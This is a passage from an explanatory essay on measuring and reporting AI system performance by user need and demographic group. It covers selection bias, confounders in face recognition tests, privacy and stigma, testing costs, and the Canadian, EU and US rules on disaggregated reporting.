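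The income model's predicted probabilities also did not mean the same thing for a combined group of 8,910 Native Americans and Pacific Islanders as they did for others. Training a separate model for each group fixed this, but adding race and ethnicity to the shared model didn't. The researchers suggest that the shared model may have fitted this group poorly because the group was so small, which would make the error avoidable.

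These experiments show that the method can separate different kinds of gap in real data, but they do not show which causal diagram is right, because nobody knows the true causes. The researchers also did not use the survey's weights, so the results may not represent California's population.

### People missing from the data

Reweighting can't correct for cases that never reached the test. Their absence can cause selection bias, where the way people enter the data distorts the result. Suppose half of group B's hard cases are missing because those users gave up before submitting anything. Of every 100 cases, 40 easy ones and 30 hard ones remain, and the system gets 59 of these 70 right. B's score rises from 80% to 84%, even though the system has helped no additional users. If the evaluator counted the 30 missing cases as failures, the score would be 59%.

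How selection into the data affects a predictive model depends on what determined who was included. Pfohl and colleagues show that if selection depended only on the inputs and group membership, the best predictor for each group still gives the right probabilities for the full population. If selection depended only on the outcome, the probabilities are wrong, but people with the same prediction still have the same true risk in every group. If it depended on both the outcome and group membership, people with the same prediction may have different true risks in different groups.

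In one simulation, people without the outcome had an 80% chance of being included in the data. People with the outcome had a 50% chance if they were in one group and a 25% chance if they were in the other. If half of each group had the outcome, it would appear in 38% of the first group's records and 24% of the second's. A model fitted to these records would underestimate the risk in both groups, and by more in the second. It would still look accurate in a test on similar records, so the evaluator needs outside information about who is missing to detect the error.

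### Three ways to handle other factors

Evaluators can deal with possible confounders when they design a test. Barocas and colleagues describe three ways to do this and give an example of a confounder from face recognition.

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) found that face recognition software tested on police photographs failed to match two pictures of the same person more often for Asian people and American Indians than for white and Black people. They warned that the difference "might not be related to race", because the time between the two photographs may have differed between groups, and ageing makes a face harder to match. They had not yet analysed this, and the study did not try to establish causes.

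One approach is to make the data representative of the people and conditions in actual use. Here the evaluator would keep the photographs as the police took them, with whatever time gaps they have. The result describes what happens with such photographs, but the time gaps may be specific to this collection. Barocas and colleagues consider this approach suitable for exploratory evaluations but not for confirmatory ones.

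An evaluator can also hold the factor constant, for example by using only pairs of photographs taken five years apart. Any remaining difference between the groups could not then be due to different time gaps. But the evaluator would miss a problem that appears only after 20 years. Similarly, if glasses confused the software more when women wore them, a test using only photographs without glasses would miss that problem.

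A test under one set of conditions can miss a problem that appears under another. Grother and colleagues found that Black people had the lowest rate of missed matches in well-lit police photographs. In photographs from border crossings, people born in Africa often had the highest rate. The researchers saw that bright backgrounds in these photographs had often left dark skin underexposed. NIST now warns that overexposure of fair skin can cause missed matches too.

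The third approach is to vary the factor and report results for each combination, such as each racial group at time gaps of one, five, ten and 20 years. This gives the most conclusive evidence, but it needs the most data and a record of every factor. If the time gaps are distributed differently in each group, a regression model can adjust for this, but it can't separate factors that always occur together. If everyone with glasses is in poor light and nobody else is, the evaluator can't tell whether the glasses or the light causes the errors.

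A plausible explanation for a gap may account for only part of it. In *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025), controlling the brightness of faces in the photographs reduced a gap in face recognition between two demographic groups by about 30–58%. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) found that average image quality differed between photographs of African-American and Caucasian people, but that this did not account for the differences in their similarity scores.

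### When to adjust and when to use raw results

In the example of easy and hard cases, the system fails in 20% of group B's cases and 10% of group A's. The groups' reweighted scores are equal, but members of group B still face the higher failure rate.

Suppose group B consists of blind people who photograph tins and letters, and the hard cases are blurred photographs. Adjusting for blur estimates how well the system would work for blind people if their photographs were as sharp as everyone else's. But the blur comes from taking photographs without sight, so the adjustment removes the need the evaluator wanted to test.

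The adjusted result still helps the developer find a remedy. It shows that blur explains the gap, so the developer could train the model on more blurred photographs or have the app prompt users to hold the phone still. If these prompts raised the share of sharp photographs from 40% to 80%, the group's score would rise to 90% without a change to the model.

Health researchers make a similar distinction. *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (2019) separates "allowable" factors, which researchers may adjust for when they define a disparity, from "non-allowable" ones, and treats the choice as a value judgement about equity. *A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions* (2024) describes non-allowable factors as those that would be unethical or inequitable to adjust for, and allows only age and sex in its own application. By this standard, blur is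 non-allowable when the question is whether blind people can use a product.

Answering coverage questions therefore requires raw results. A buyer who wants to know how many blind customers a product will fail needs its success rate on the photographs those customers actually take. Answering the fairness question of whether a product works equally well for blind and sighted people also requires raw results.

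To answer questions about causes, an evaluator has to adjust for differences between cases by comparing similar ones. The evaluator needs to do this to find out whether a system treats two equally qualified job applicants differently, or whether a developer should work on blur or something else. The evaluator also needs to adjust when judging whether a system has improved between two tests with different users, since its score may have risen only because people with hard cases left.

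Raw results should still reflect real conditions. If every blind participant in a laboratory test had to use an old phone with a poor camera, the evaluator should correct for the phone, because it was an accident of the test. Whether to correct for uneven time gaps between face photographs may depend on where the system will be used. A passport office that replaces everyone's photograph every ten years should adjust for uneven gaps in the test data, but a police force whose own photographs have the same gaps should not, because its searches will produce the same errors.

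## Whether results should be reported by need and group

A developer who measures a system's results by need and group can use them to fix the system without showing them to anyone. Customers and regulators learn of a failure only if someone publishes the results, but publishing also has drawbacks.

### The case for publishing

The argument for publishing these results has four premises: averages can hide serious failures, users and buyers can't easily discover these failures, publication leads developers to fix them, and the fixes often help other people too. Version 1 of the bank's chatbot, which failed every screen-reader user, illustrates the first premise.

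The second premise is true of most people most of the time. A blind customer can find out whether a bank's chatbot works for her by trying it, but she may have to open an account first. A rejected job applicant usually can't find out at all. Outside evaluators have more expertise, but Barocas and colleagues point out that they can't independently test some systems because the outputs aren't publicly accessible. Developers are best placed to test their own systems, but they also have the least reason to publish a bad result.

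The best evidence for the third premise is what happened after Gender Shades. In 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested the three companies' products on the same portraits. The error rate for women with darker skin had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% for Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% for Face++ and from 34.7% to 17.0% for IBM. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not named, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. This comparison suggests that being named made a difference, although nobody had measured the Amazon and Kairos products earlier. The retest also can't show how well the repairs worked on other faces, because it used the same portraits.

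Gender Shades compared rival companies in one table, which gave journalists a ranking and each company a competitor to catch up with. A developer's report on its own product creates much less pressure, so the fixes that followed Gender Shades don't show that self-reporting would lead to similar ones.

### Do repairs for some users help everyone?

Ramps cut into pavements for wheelchair users also help people with prams and suitcases, which designers call the curb-cut effect. Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in the board-game product from the GenderMag field study in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*. In the game, two AI players, Blue and Red, try to get four in a row on a 36-square board, and charts show how highly Blue rates each possible move.

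The product's developers had made 13 changes to suit Abi, the cautious persona who likes to gather information before acting. One change let users hover over a chart to see Blue's estimated chances of winning, losing and drawing. Another added a list of the five moves Blue had rated highest on its last turn.

The 69 participants had no background in AI, and most were students at one university. They were spread across 17 sessions, which the researchers randomly assigned to the original version (34 people) or the redesigned one (35 people). Participants watched three games, predicted Blue's next move 17 times and wrote comments about how Blue was playing. The researchers scored the comments for understanding, adding points for correct ideas, such as that Blue ignored its opponent's moves, and deducting them for mistaken ones, such as that Blue was learning. They also used Blue's ratings of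 the squares to calculate how far each prediction was from Blue's actual choice.

| Average result | Original | Redesigned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, everyone (higher is better) | 109.1 | 129.1 | 0.049, one-tailed |
| Understanding, people with at least three Abi styles | 112.8 | 141.1 | 0.030, one-tailed |
| Understanding, women | 99.1 | 127.5 | 0.015, one-tailed |
| Prediction error, everyone (lower is better) | 0.113 | 0.126 | 0.089, two-tailed |

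The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the redesign had no effect. A one-tailed test counts only differences in the expected direction, which halves the p-value here. Hamid and colleagues said they used one for understanding because earlier studies had unanimously found that GenderMag helped. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.10 for everyone's understanding, so the evidence that the redesign improved understanding is about as strong as the evidence that it made predictions worse. The evidence for both effects may be weaker than it looks, because the researchers randomised 17 sessions but analysed the data as if they had randomised 69 individuals.

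The list of top moves probably contributed to both results. It made Blue's reasoning easier to see, but its ratings came from the previous turn, and Red's reply could make them useless. On one turn, the right answer was a square not on the list. Only 8 of the 35 people with the redesigned version predicted it, compared with 20 of the 34 with the original.

Most of the gain in understanding went to the people the developers had designed for, the 38 participants with at least three Abi styles. If they were split evenly between the versions, the redesign raised their average by 28 points and everyone else's by about 10, too small a gain to be reliable in a study of this size. The gap between the median scores of men and women shrank from 44 points to 24, but that figure is also uncertain because the study included only 28 men.

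The original version also probably didn't serve the Abi-like participants worst, since their average with it was 112.8, slightly above the average for everyone who used it. The women's average was below that overall average, so women having more of Abi's styles can't alone explain the gender gap in this experiment.

The experiment gives modest support to the idea that designing for one kind of user can help others. It also gives a clear example of how a helpful feature can mislead people. Hamid and colleagues acknowledge that the game may not represent other uses of AI and that nothing depended on the participants' predictions. However, the argument for publishing doesn't depend on the fourth premise. The bank should label its payment button for screen readers even though doing so helps hardly anyone else.

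### Measuring, publishing and requiring equal results

People who disagree about group reporting are sometimes discussing different policies. A developer can measure results by need or group and either keep them private or publish them. A regulator can require the results to be equal, or at least above some minimum.

Measuring results by need and group, publishing them, and requiring them to be equal raise different objections. Measuring requires information about who has which need or belongs to which group, so it raises privacy problems even if nothing is published. Publishing requires no more information, but it can stigmatise people or mislead buyers. A rule that results must be equal may also leave a developer no way to comply except by making the system worse for the people it serves better, without improving it for anyone else.

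Someone can therefore support publishing results by need and group but oppose a rule that the results be equal. A minimum for every need is easier to defend than such a rule, because it doesn't reward lowering the best results to match the worst.

### Privacy and stigma

Reporting results for people with a rare condition requires recording who has it, and it is easy to identify people from such records. Accessibility Standards Canada says that disability data therefore needs more protection than other data.

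Published results can also reveal private information about a person without naming them. Suppose a company reports that 27 of its 30 disabled employees finished a course with an AI tutor, and that 27 of the 29 who don't control a computer with their eyes finished it. Anyone can subtract one result from the other and learn that the only employee who uses eye control did not finish.

Evaluators can reduce these risks by asking people what they need instead of asking for a diagnosis, recruiting volunteers who understand what will be published, and withholding the figures for very small groups. They must also check that readers can't recover a withheld figure by subtraction. Withholding figures conflicts with the advice to publish raw counts beside statistical estimates, but for the smallest groups, a description of the fault gives nearly the same warning. "The tutor's menus don't respond to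 eye control" is more useful to a buyer than "0 of 1", and it doesn't reveal whether the employee finished the course.

Recruiting volunteers also avoids some problems with web data. Barocas and colleagues note that photographers usually choose the licence for an image, so the people in it may never have agreed to its use. An Illinois law on biometric information has led to many lawsuits over how companies collect and use such data.

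Privacy rules can stop a company from testing at all. Some of the product teams that Madaio and colleagues studied had no approved way to collect demographic data. Because of one team's agreements with customers, collecting it would have required substantial changes to the team's software or data-sharing policies. Several teams considered asking the company's own employees to volunteer information, but one participant objected that this would cover only people who "type like us, talk like us". The best solution is probably a panel of paid volunteers whose data the company keeps apart from its customers' records.

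Stigma is harder to prevent. A headline that speech recognition "struggles with Black speakers" may lead some readers to think something is wrong with how Black people speak. An employer who reads that dictation software works badly for people with dysarthria might avoid hiring them. Barocas and colleagues add that inferring people's groups from their appearance can itself stigmatise or alienate them.

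Reporting results by need helps because it describes what the product can't do. For example, "The software cuts users off after a two-second pause" identifies a fault in the software and suggests how to fix it. But a report that left out the group would hide failures triggered by identity itself, such as a hiring system's response to applicants' names. Leaving out the group wouldn't protect its members either, since they would face the same failures without an explanation. Evaluators should ask members of the group how to word the results before publishing them.

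### The cost of testing

Suppose each tester costs $100. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 85% to 80% takes about 900 people with the need and 900 without it. Testing eight needs with one shared comparison group would take nine groups of 900 people and cost $810,000. Few start-ups could afford that, so a strict rule might leave the market to large companies.

A small developer could instead have five people with each need try the product, which would cost $4,000. This would find many of the obvious faults but wouldn't give reliable percentages. A company that builds on another company's AI model could also use the model developer's published results and concentrate its own testing on what it adds, such as the chat window and the payment button.

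Requirements should depend partly on how much a failure could harm people. A start-up that makes a recipe app can reasonably run only the $4,000 test. One that sells software for rejecting job applicants should do much more, because the applicants bear the consequences of an inadequate test.

Besides money, companies can lack the experience and time for testing. Participants in the study by Madaio and colleagues worked for technology companies and still lacked experience in collecting suitable data. One product manager described constant pressure to release products in more languages and places, and expected resistance to "anything that slows that trajectory". A requirement to publish results could help employees like him because they would no longer have to persuade their managers that testing is worth a delay.

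### Tuning and selective reporting

If developers know which groups a report will cover, they may improve the system for those groups and neglect everyone else. A developer that publishes results for screen-reader users and second-language writers has no extra reason to help people with aphasia, and might even spend less time on their needs to improve the published figures.

An aggregate score also gives developers a reason to neglect every small group. Publishing eight separate results at least gives them a reason to care about eight groups. Evaluators can change some of the needs each year or keep part of the test secret until it is over. New testers are essential because a system may improve for last year's testers without improving for other users.

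The choice of metric can also mislead. A team working on text prediction told Madaio and colleagues that the company usually judged its features by how often people accepted a suggestion, which the team did not consider a measure of success. A person who types with difficulty might accept a poor suggestion because correcting it takes less effort than writing the sentence, so a high acceptance rate could be mistaken for good service.

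Reporting only a few favourable categories can also give false reassurance. A table that shows similar scores for men and women and for three age groups looks thorough, but it doesn't show whether a blind person can use the product. Developers can mislead readers this way even when they leave out no real failure. Suppose a chatbot works for 80% of people in each of 20 groups, and its developer tests 50 people from each. By chance, the five best scores will average about 87%, so publishing only those five would make the product look better than it is.

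The remedy is to choose the groups before the test and publish a result for each, along with a list of important needs left out. This is how part of a report on the city's benefits chatbot might look, with invented results:

| Need | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use without sight | 60 | 49 finished an application without help (82%) |
| Short, plain answers | 200 | 150 finished an application without help (75%) |
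| Use with a braille display | Fewer than 10 | No score; the display garbled tables, and the city is repairing this |
| Use without precise hand movements | Fewer than 10 | No score; the upload button was too small, and the city has enlarged it |
| Use with aphasia | None | Not tested; the city plans to test this next |

The last row is one of the most useful, though it would be easy to leave out. Someone with aphasia learns from it that the city doesn't know whether the chatbot will work for her, and an organisation for people who have had strokes learns what to ask the city for.

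### The objection to dividing people into groups

Some critics oppose sorting people by race or sex at all. They argue that it treats people as representatives of a category and reinforces distinctions that should matter less. This objection is weak against most reports by need, because counting how many screen-reader users can pay a bill implies nothing about their character or place in society.

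The objection is more serious for race, but someone who thinks employers should ignore race still needs a way to check that hiring software ignores it. One way is to test the software with made-up names, which doesn't require recording any real applicant's race.

The critics have a stronger case against requiring equal results than against reporting results by group. A developer could meet such a requirement by using a different cut-off for each race, which means treating two applicants with the same score differently. Publishing a gap between groups doesn't commit anyone to using different cut-offs.

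### Canada's standard

The Canadian standard on accessible and equitable AI, published in December 2025, covers measuring, reporting and comparable performance in three short clauses:

- Clause 11.1.2 requires organisations to validate and tune AI systems so that they perform comparably for disabled people and others in accuracy, reliability and robustness.
- Clause 11.1.3 requires them to assess and report performance with disaggregated results for people with disabilities.
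- Clause 11.2.3 requires them to choose accuracy criteria that fit their risk assessment and capture harms to disabled people who are outliers in the data. It recommends disaggregated metrics and attention to the context of use.

None of the three clauses specifies types of disability, metrics or thresholds. Without a threshold, "comparably" could mean a gap of one point or ten. An organisation could apparently satisfy clause 11.1.3 with a single score for everyone with a disability, which could hide opposite needs, such as for a faster or slower synthetic voice. The clause doesn't specify who should receive the report, so it isn't clear that the public would see it.

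Accessibility Standards Canada left out these details deliberately. In the standard's introduction, it accepts that precise, testable specifications make compliance easier, but argues that they would not address the diversity of disabled people or keep up with changes in AI. It promises more precise technical guidance later.

This is a good reason not to fix a list of disabilities or set one threshold for every product, but a weaker reason for saying so little about what organisations should report. The standard could have required them to state which needs they tested, which they left out, how many people took part and what counted as success. Those requirements would suit almost any AI system and wouldn't go out of date when the technology changed.

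Other clauses partly fill the gaps. Organisations must work with national disability organisations and experts to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and must change their tests when they find they have overlooked something. They must also keep a public registry of harms, contested decisions and reported barriers. This duty to publish is clearer than the one in clause 11.1.3, although the registry can't show what share of people a system fails. Before an organisation buys an AI system, neutral experts must verify that the system meets the accessibility and equity criteria. If it later stops meeting them, the organisation must suspend it until the problem is fixed or stop using it altogether.

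These duties apply only to organisations that choose to follow the standard. Accessibility Standards Canada has no power to enforce it, although it can recommend its standards to the responsible minister. Unless the government makes the standard binding, the organisations that adopt it will probably be those already most willing to test.

### European rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires results by group only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. The company that develops such a system must document its accuracy for the specific people or groups on whom it is meant to be used. When appropriate, the instructions for use must also describe its performance for them. The Act doesn't list the groups. The documentation is for regulators and the instructions are for the organisation that uses the system, so a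 rejected applicant might see neither.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026, and according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it postponed the high-risk obligations to 2027 and 2028.

The amendment also changed the rules on using sensitive data to test for bias. In EU law, "special categories" of personal data include health and ethnic origin, but not age or gender. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extends this permission to developers of all other AI systems and models, and to organisations that use AI systems.

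The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that bias can also come from how an organisation uses a system, and that it can arise in systems that don't count as high-risk. Its example is a tool that assesses applications for permits or licences and effectively shuts some groups out of public services.

The permission is narrow. The bias must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination, and using the data must be strictly necessary to detect and correct it. The European Commission had proposed a looser test of simple necessity, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the legislators restored the stricter one. Article 4a also sets six conditions:

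- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with measures such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that is sooner.
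- The organisation records why it needed the data.

The first condition may be easier to meet than it looks, because simulated users are often a poor substitute for real people. Other conditions could make good testing harder. A ban on access by other parties may prevent a company from giving its test data to an independent auditor. If the company has to delete the data after a repair, it will need new data to check whether the next version has brought the problem back.

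An evaluator who recruits volunteers can avoid some of these difficulties, because European data protection law separately allows the use of sensitive data with a person's explicit consent. Article 4a matters most to a company that wants to test for bias with records it already holds.

Article 4a extends the permission to test for bias to systems that are not high-risk, but it explicitly creates no obligation to do so. A company that makes an ordinary chatbot can no longer say the law leaves it no way to use such data, but it can still decide not to test.

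### Federal policy in the United States

No U.S. federal law requires AI developers in general to publish results by need or group, and federal policy since 2025 has reduced the pressure on them to look for gaps. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to make enforcing disparate-impact rules a low priority. Under these rules, a practice can be illegal because it harms one group more than another, even if nobody intended to discriminate. According to the order, the threat of lawsuits pushes employers to take race into account.

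The order targets liability for unequal results and doesn't prohibit anyone from measuring or publishing them. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so job applicants can still sue employers over disparate impact under civil rights law. But an employer that fears federal enforcement less has less reason to ask a software supplier for results by group. In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan also recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's AI risk management framework, which many companies use voluntarily.

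Federal agencies still require medical research to report results separately by group, and NIST still reports face recognition results this way. So the government accepts the method in fields where it has long been used, but has not extended it to AI products in general.

### What developers publish

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a standard format for such reporting, called a model card. It is a short document that accompanies an AI model and describes its intended uses, its limits and its performance for different groups. They wanted cards to report results for single characteristics and for combinations of them. Their example card, for software that detects smiles, showed that the software's "smiling" answers were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

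Two years later, Barocas and colleagues wrote that developers usually did not disclose disaggregated evaluations, but that this might change if model cards became common. The main laboratories now release model cards or longer "system cards" with their new models. But a card can describe a model's abilities and dangers at length without reporting how well the model works for different users.

Some cards do include results by group. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave the model's accuracy on a professionally translated exam in each of 13 languages, including Bengali and Yoruba. These results tell a Yoruba speaker more than an average would. But the questions were professionally written, so the results don't measure how the model handles spelling mistakes, mixed languages or dictated speech.

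OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, came closer to testing a need. The company asked the same questions in its own standard voices and in 27 more varied voices from people in many countries. Accuracy was slightly but not significantly lower with the varied voices. OpenAI combined the results for all 27 into one score per task, so the model could have failed badly with one or two voices without changing the score much.

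Many of the fairness tests in system cards concern the people mentioned in a question, not the person asking it. For example, Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 included BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that test for stereotypes. In one question, a grandfather and grandson try to book a taxi with an app, and the model has to choose which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model could get every such question right and still give an older user worse instructions for booking the taxi.

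Developers can test how a model treats its users without collecting sensitive data. In a 2024 study, OpenAI changed only the user's name and compared ChatGPT's responses. It found no difference in overall quality between names associated with different genders, races or ethnicities, and judged that fewer than 1% of the differences it did find reflected a harmful stereotype. But a name doesn't indicate whether a user needs short sentences or uses a screen reader, so developers have to recruit users with those needs to find out how well the model serves them.
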